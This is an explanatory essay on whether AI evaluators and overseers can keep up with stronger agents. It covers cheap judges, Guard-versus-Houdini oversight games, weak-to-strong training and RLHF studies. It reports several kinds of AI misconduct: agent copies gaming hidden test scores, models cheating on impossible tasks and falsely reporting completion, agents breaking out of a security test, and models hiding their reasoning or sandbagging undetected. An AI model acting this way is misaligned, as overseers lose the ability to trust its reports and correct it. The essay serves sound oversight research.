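Christiano's agenda aims for AI that can compete with systems whose developers take no such precautions. Suppose a careful developer checks 5% of outputs with an overseer that makes 156 calls per check, while a rival uses a reward model that adds 10% to the cost of running the agent. With the same budget, the rival can run its agent eight times as often.

Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown could be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works. Dai suspected the disadvantage would continue after training. An agent trained on a simple reward might learn an accurate internal model of it and use it to quickly test many possible actions. An agent trained by a compute-intensive overseer would need a more complicated model, so it could test fewer actions with the same computing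 power.

The best evidence on how much developers save by using a cheaper judge comes from Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using a range of AI judges, and had three leading models grade the results. One of these, Claude Opus 4.6, cost $133.20 per thousand answers graded, while the open model Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45. At those prices, grading the 96,000 answers in a training run would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. The leading models were too expensive to use in training, and some runs with other judges didn't finish, partly because of grading costs.

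Gemma, the cheap judge, produced 95% of the available improvement on average, so a developer may have little reason to pay 296 times as much. But Gemma was still about three times the size of the largest agent, so the result does not show that a judge can be weaker than the agent it trains. When a model with 8 billion parameters was trained with itself as the judge, it ended up worse than before training, even though that judge had agreed with the leading models about as often as Gemma had.

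Averages can also hide the failures that matter most for safety. The cheapest judges that met a basic accuracy standard trailed the best by 2.7 points on average, but by 6.2 points on one set of medical questions. An exploit that appears once in a thousand answers would hardly change either figure, and the leading models that marked the answers might miss it too.

Raychev and colleagues found that, for judges that answered at once, doubling the agent's size went with a gain of 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. They did not treat these figures as a rule for dividing computing power, but the figures suggest that a developer who chose by ratings alone would often enlarge the agent first, shrinking the evaluator's lead each time. These were small research models, and leading companies may choose quite different ratios of agent to judge size for their largest systems.

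## What happens once the agent is ahead of its evaluator

If a developer keeps enlarging the agent while limiting the resources given to its judge, the agent's work will eventually be too hard for the judge to assess properly. Amplification is meant to prevent this, so its value depends partly on how much harm would result if the overseer fell behind.

### Two predictions

Christiano's 2014 essay on approval-directed agents predicted that they would fail gracefully. If the agent Arthur was smarter than its overseer Hugh expected, the only problem would be that Arthur could not use all its intelligence to make excellent plans. Christiano called this a serious problem, but one people could fix by trial and error. A careless overseer would also do little harm. If Hugh was apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would not aggressively pursue a distorted version of his values. It would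 work listlessly, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had deliberately approved of actions that hid the mistake.

The outcome is much worse in Turner's story of the son who cares only about the ratings his mother gives him. After he overtakes her, his ratings keep rising while his work gets worse.

The disagreement is partly about why the agent chooses its actions. Christiano hoped that approval would guide the agent's thinking as well as its behaviour, so that Arthur would make a calculation because Hugh would approve of making it. Such an agent would not search for Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh would not approve of the search. Turner's agent aims for the rating itself, and looking for mistakes is a good way to get it. Christiano granted in his essay that an agent which simply maximized Hugh's approval might find and take actions that he had wrongly rated highly.

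The outcome also depends on how the overseer rates a plan it doesn't understand. The table gives invented ratings for three plans an agent might propose.

| Plan | True value | Rating from a wary overseer | Rating from a trusting overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Brilliant but obscure | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Harmful, obscure and impressive | −10 | 1 | 9 |

The agent does best by proposing the ordinary plan to the wary overseer and the harmful plan to the trusting one. With the wary overseer, its extra ability is wasted, as Christiano predicted. Wariness also does not protect the overseer from a harmful plan that it wrongly believes it understands, and Christiano thought that refusing every obscure proposal would mean giving up much of what AI could do.

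### Contests between a Guard and a Houdini

Researchers at MIT measured how a weaker overseer fares by setting AI models against one another in games. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, called the overseer the Guard and the model trying to get past it the Houdini. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

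p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9% of games.

Each model had one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini for every game. For general ability, the researchers used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once there was nothing more to learn. A simple counting game with a known perfect strategy followed this pattern. They then studied four games that resemble oversight:

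- **Mafia.** One player secretly eliminates the others, and five villagers, who are the Guards, try to vote that player out.
- **Debate.** The Guard judges a debate between two models.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini hides a fault in a program that must still pass its original tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames.** An AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates the events and decides whether it escaped.

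The table shows which side gained more from extra general ability and the projected chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general ability is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | Gains more from extra ability | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Even the best figure is below 52%, and a debate judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

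These projections already account for a chain of overseers. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for the next, as in Christiano's bootstrapping but without the teams of copies. Adding links makes the gap at each one smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every link, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each link.

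Engels and colleagues calculated this product for chains of one to 20 links and chose the length with the highest result. To see the trade-off in a simplified case, suppose the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both roles. The results depend on which side the game favours when the players are equally able.

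| Links | Game that favours the Guard by 400 points | Even game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 58% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 56% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 52% | 1.7% |

Two links are best in the game that favours the Guard. In the even game, the researchers proved that a single link is best, and every additional link makes things worse. If the game overwhelmingly favours the Guard, the best number approaches the gap × ln(10) / 400, or about one link for every 174 points of the gap.

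Bootstrapping therefore helps only if catching an equally able cheat is easier than cheating. Amplification could make catching easier. In an otherwise even game, a team of copies that plays the Guard 400 points better than one copy does would raise the best chance from 9% to 58%, and a team 800 points better would raise it to 94%.

Even a 94% chance of success may be too low if developers have to succeed with every new generation of models. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control would last if any failure were permanent. With a 6% chance of failure per generation and a new generation every three months, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after about 34 months.

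The projections have several weaknesses. The researchers never ran a complete chain, and they assumed that the links were independent. They prompted the Houdinis to be deceptive, so the games start with a motive like that of Turner's agent and don't test whether training produces it. The projection for Backdoor Code is also much more pessimistic than the results of the games themselves, in which even the strongest Houdinis did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards.

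Extra ability also did not always make the Houdinis better at deception. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. In Debate and Wargames, the Houdinis' ratings barely rose with general ability. This is some evidence against Turner's expectation, although the Houdinis were prompted models playing short games and had not been trained to fool their particular Guards.

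### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers might also accept that their evaluator will be weaker than the agent and try to train the agent well anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
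3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(score after weak labels − small model's score) / (score after correct answers − small model's score)

If the small model scores 60%, and the larger model scores 70% after training on the small model's labels and 80% after training on correct answers, then the larger model has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%. The larger model can outperform the small one because it has already learned a lot, and the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do.

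On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the larger models recovered more than 20% of the gap even with a very weak teacher, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. They did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. Reward models do this task, so the method did worst at producing an evaluator.

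Simple changes helped. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, encouraging the student to trust its own confident predictions when they contradicted the labels raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess puzzles. But the students learned from fixed labels, and the researchers did not then train an agent against the resulting evaluators, so nothing in the experiment rewarded a model for finding its teacher's mistakes.

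*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of saved versions of language models and found that the ability to outdo a weak teacher emerges in a distinct transition during pre-training, a model's initial training on large amounts of data. Weak-to-strong generalization may therefore offer little help with skills that pre-training does not provide.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines the most dangerous errors, in which the strong model is confidently wrong about examples its teacher was unsure about. Of the quantities the researchers studied, the strong model's variance, which measures how unsteady its predictions are, was most closely associated with these errors. They suggest using it as an early warning.

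Two other methods try to limit the damage from bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) leaves out weak labels that might do harm. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the strong model several weak teachers and lets it learn how much to rely on each. The model usually relied most on the best teacher, without being told which one that was. The second method therefore gives part of the overseer's job to the model under supervision.

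Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting true answers out of a model on tasks that people can't label reliably. Some of these methods use no labels and look for answers that are consistent with one another. Others train on easy examples and hope that the lesson carries over to hard ones. The researchers made the test data more realistic in three ways:

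- They included features more noticeable to a model than truth. When the task was to sort politicians' statements into true and false, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
- They made the examples lopsided. In one test, 99% or all of the training examples were safe computer commands, as they might be for a developer looking for rare attacks.
- They mixed in questions with no definite answer, such as political opinions, to see whether the methods would be less confident about them.

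No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining methods helped only partly. The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct answers, which a developer supervising work beyond human ability would not have.

### Copies that improved the method and gamed the score

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave AI agents the problem of learning from a weak teacher. Two people first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a task about which chat answers people prefer, and their best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

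The gains did not always carry over to new settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the copies' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance.

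The copies also found ways to raise their score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it. On programming tasks, where the model had to predict whether a piece of code was correct, the copies ran the code and read off the result. They worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score went up.

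The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the test environment, the copies found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but to do so, people had to examine how the copies had earned their scores. The scores alone were not enough, even though a score on hidden answers is among the most objective evaluators a developer can have.

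### Training that made people approve wrong answers

In most training, the evaluator is a person or a model that imitates one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human ratings makes a model better at fooling people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training an agent against a reward model.

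The researchers had people check answers from the same model before and after training. For questions about a long passage, 35 evaluators had three minutes each. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. For the passage questions, the researchers used two reward models, one made for that task and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
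|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose on all three, but the answers were hardly more accurate. After training, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. On programming problems, training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code. The trained model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first one.

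The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they had not become lazy. A detector that examines a model's internal activity had found deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

A serious flaw in the experiment weakens its apparently strong support for Turner. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, but their paper had not mentioned it.

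Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. When they restored the shortened stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the model still did not game its reward. This result is closer to Christiano's listless agent than to Turner's. They did not repeat the human study, the version with the task reward model or the programming experiment, although they found that about 30% of the programming problems were also missing part of their description.

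The human measurements still show that people can become much worse at judging a model after it is trained, even when they try just as hard. For the passage questions, though, the cause was probably that the evaluator lacked information, not ability. The repair is therefore evidence for informed oversight, because once the reward model could see the story, correct answers earned more reward than answers that only sounded right.

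### High scores without the work

Developers can test directly for score gaming by setting a task that no one can complete honestly, as Vaid did with faulty tests, so that any pass is a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible programming problems, and on 20.0% when instructed not to. Claude Opus 4.6 had cheated on 45.0% without that instruction and 37.5% with it.

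*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites further figures from the companies' system cards. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has since reported a large improvement on a related test. When a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without the company's production safeguards, and Astra never did.

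Agents can also game the evaluation itself. In August 2026, METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken out of a security test and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

These cases don't show that the agents had overtaken their evaluators, since people caught them. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that the catching itself should worry developers, because training against human reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers can spot 80. If training removes 90% of those 80, reviewers will find only eight and conclude that the agent is ten times as reliable. It still makes 28 errors, 20 of which they will miss. Errors may also become harder to notice because AI systems make mistakes that a human colleague would not. For example, an agent might put a test for deception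 in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

### Signs that the evaluator has fallen behind

The clearest sign that an agent is ahead of its evaluator is a score that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality does not. VeriFine updates its judge when this happens. Developers can check for it by mixing tasks with known answers into the evaluator's work and tracking the share of wrong answers it approves. In the 2024 study, that share rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. This works only if the known tasks resemble the ones nobody can check. An evaluator that does well on short programs may still fail on long reports.

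Checking a few outputs by hand is much less reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that developers can usually spot a badly trained model this way, but that a model which has learned to mislead people will mislead developers too.

Another sign is that the agent reasons about its grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored "verbalized metagaming". It becomes "oversight gaming" if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to measure. For example, a student who wonders what the examiner wants is metagaming, and is gaming the oversight if they then memorise the marking scheme instead of learning the subject.

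This sign can disappear while the behaviour continues. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to do badly on purpose without getting caught, it succeeded. Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning, while its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI attributes the drop to better alignment, and may well be right, but it cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

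When several tests find no problems, that is reassuring only if the tests have different weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues think that safety research by AI agents will be especially prone to shared weaknesses, because the agents share weights and training data. They argue that existing methods such as debate lack a good way to combine evidence with these shared weaknesses.

When developers find that an agent is gaming its evaluator, they usually repair the evaluator or stop using it. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and that gaming becomes harder to reduce as models advance. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass alignment tests before employees can use it, and restricts its use for an initial period after that. A monitor checks everything the model does with tools and alerts people who can stop the model. OpenAI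 paused work that did not meet these rules until it complied.

Such measures depend on someone noticing the problem while it is still harmless. Christiano's hope that people could fix an overtaken overseer by trial and error depended on this too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research lacks this kind of feedback. Scientists usually find their mistakes when a later experiment fails, but developers who wrongly judge an agent to be safe may find out only after they have deployed it.
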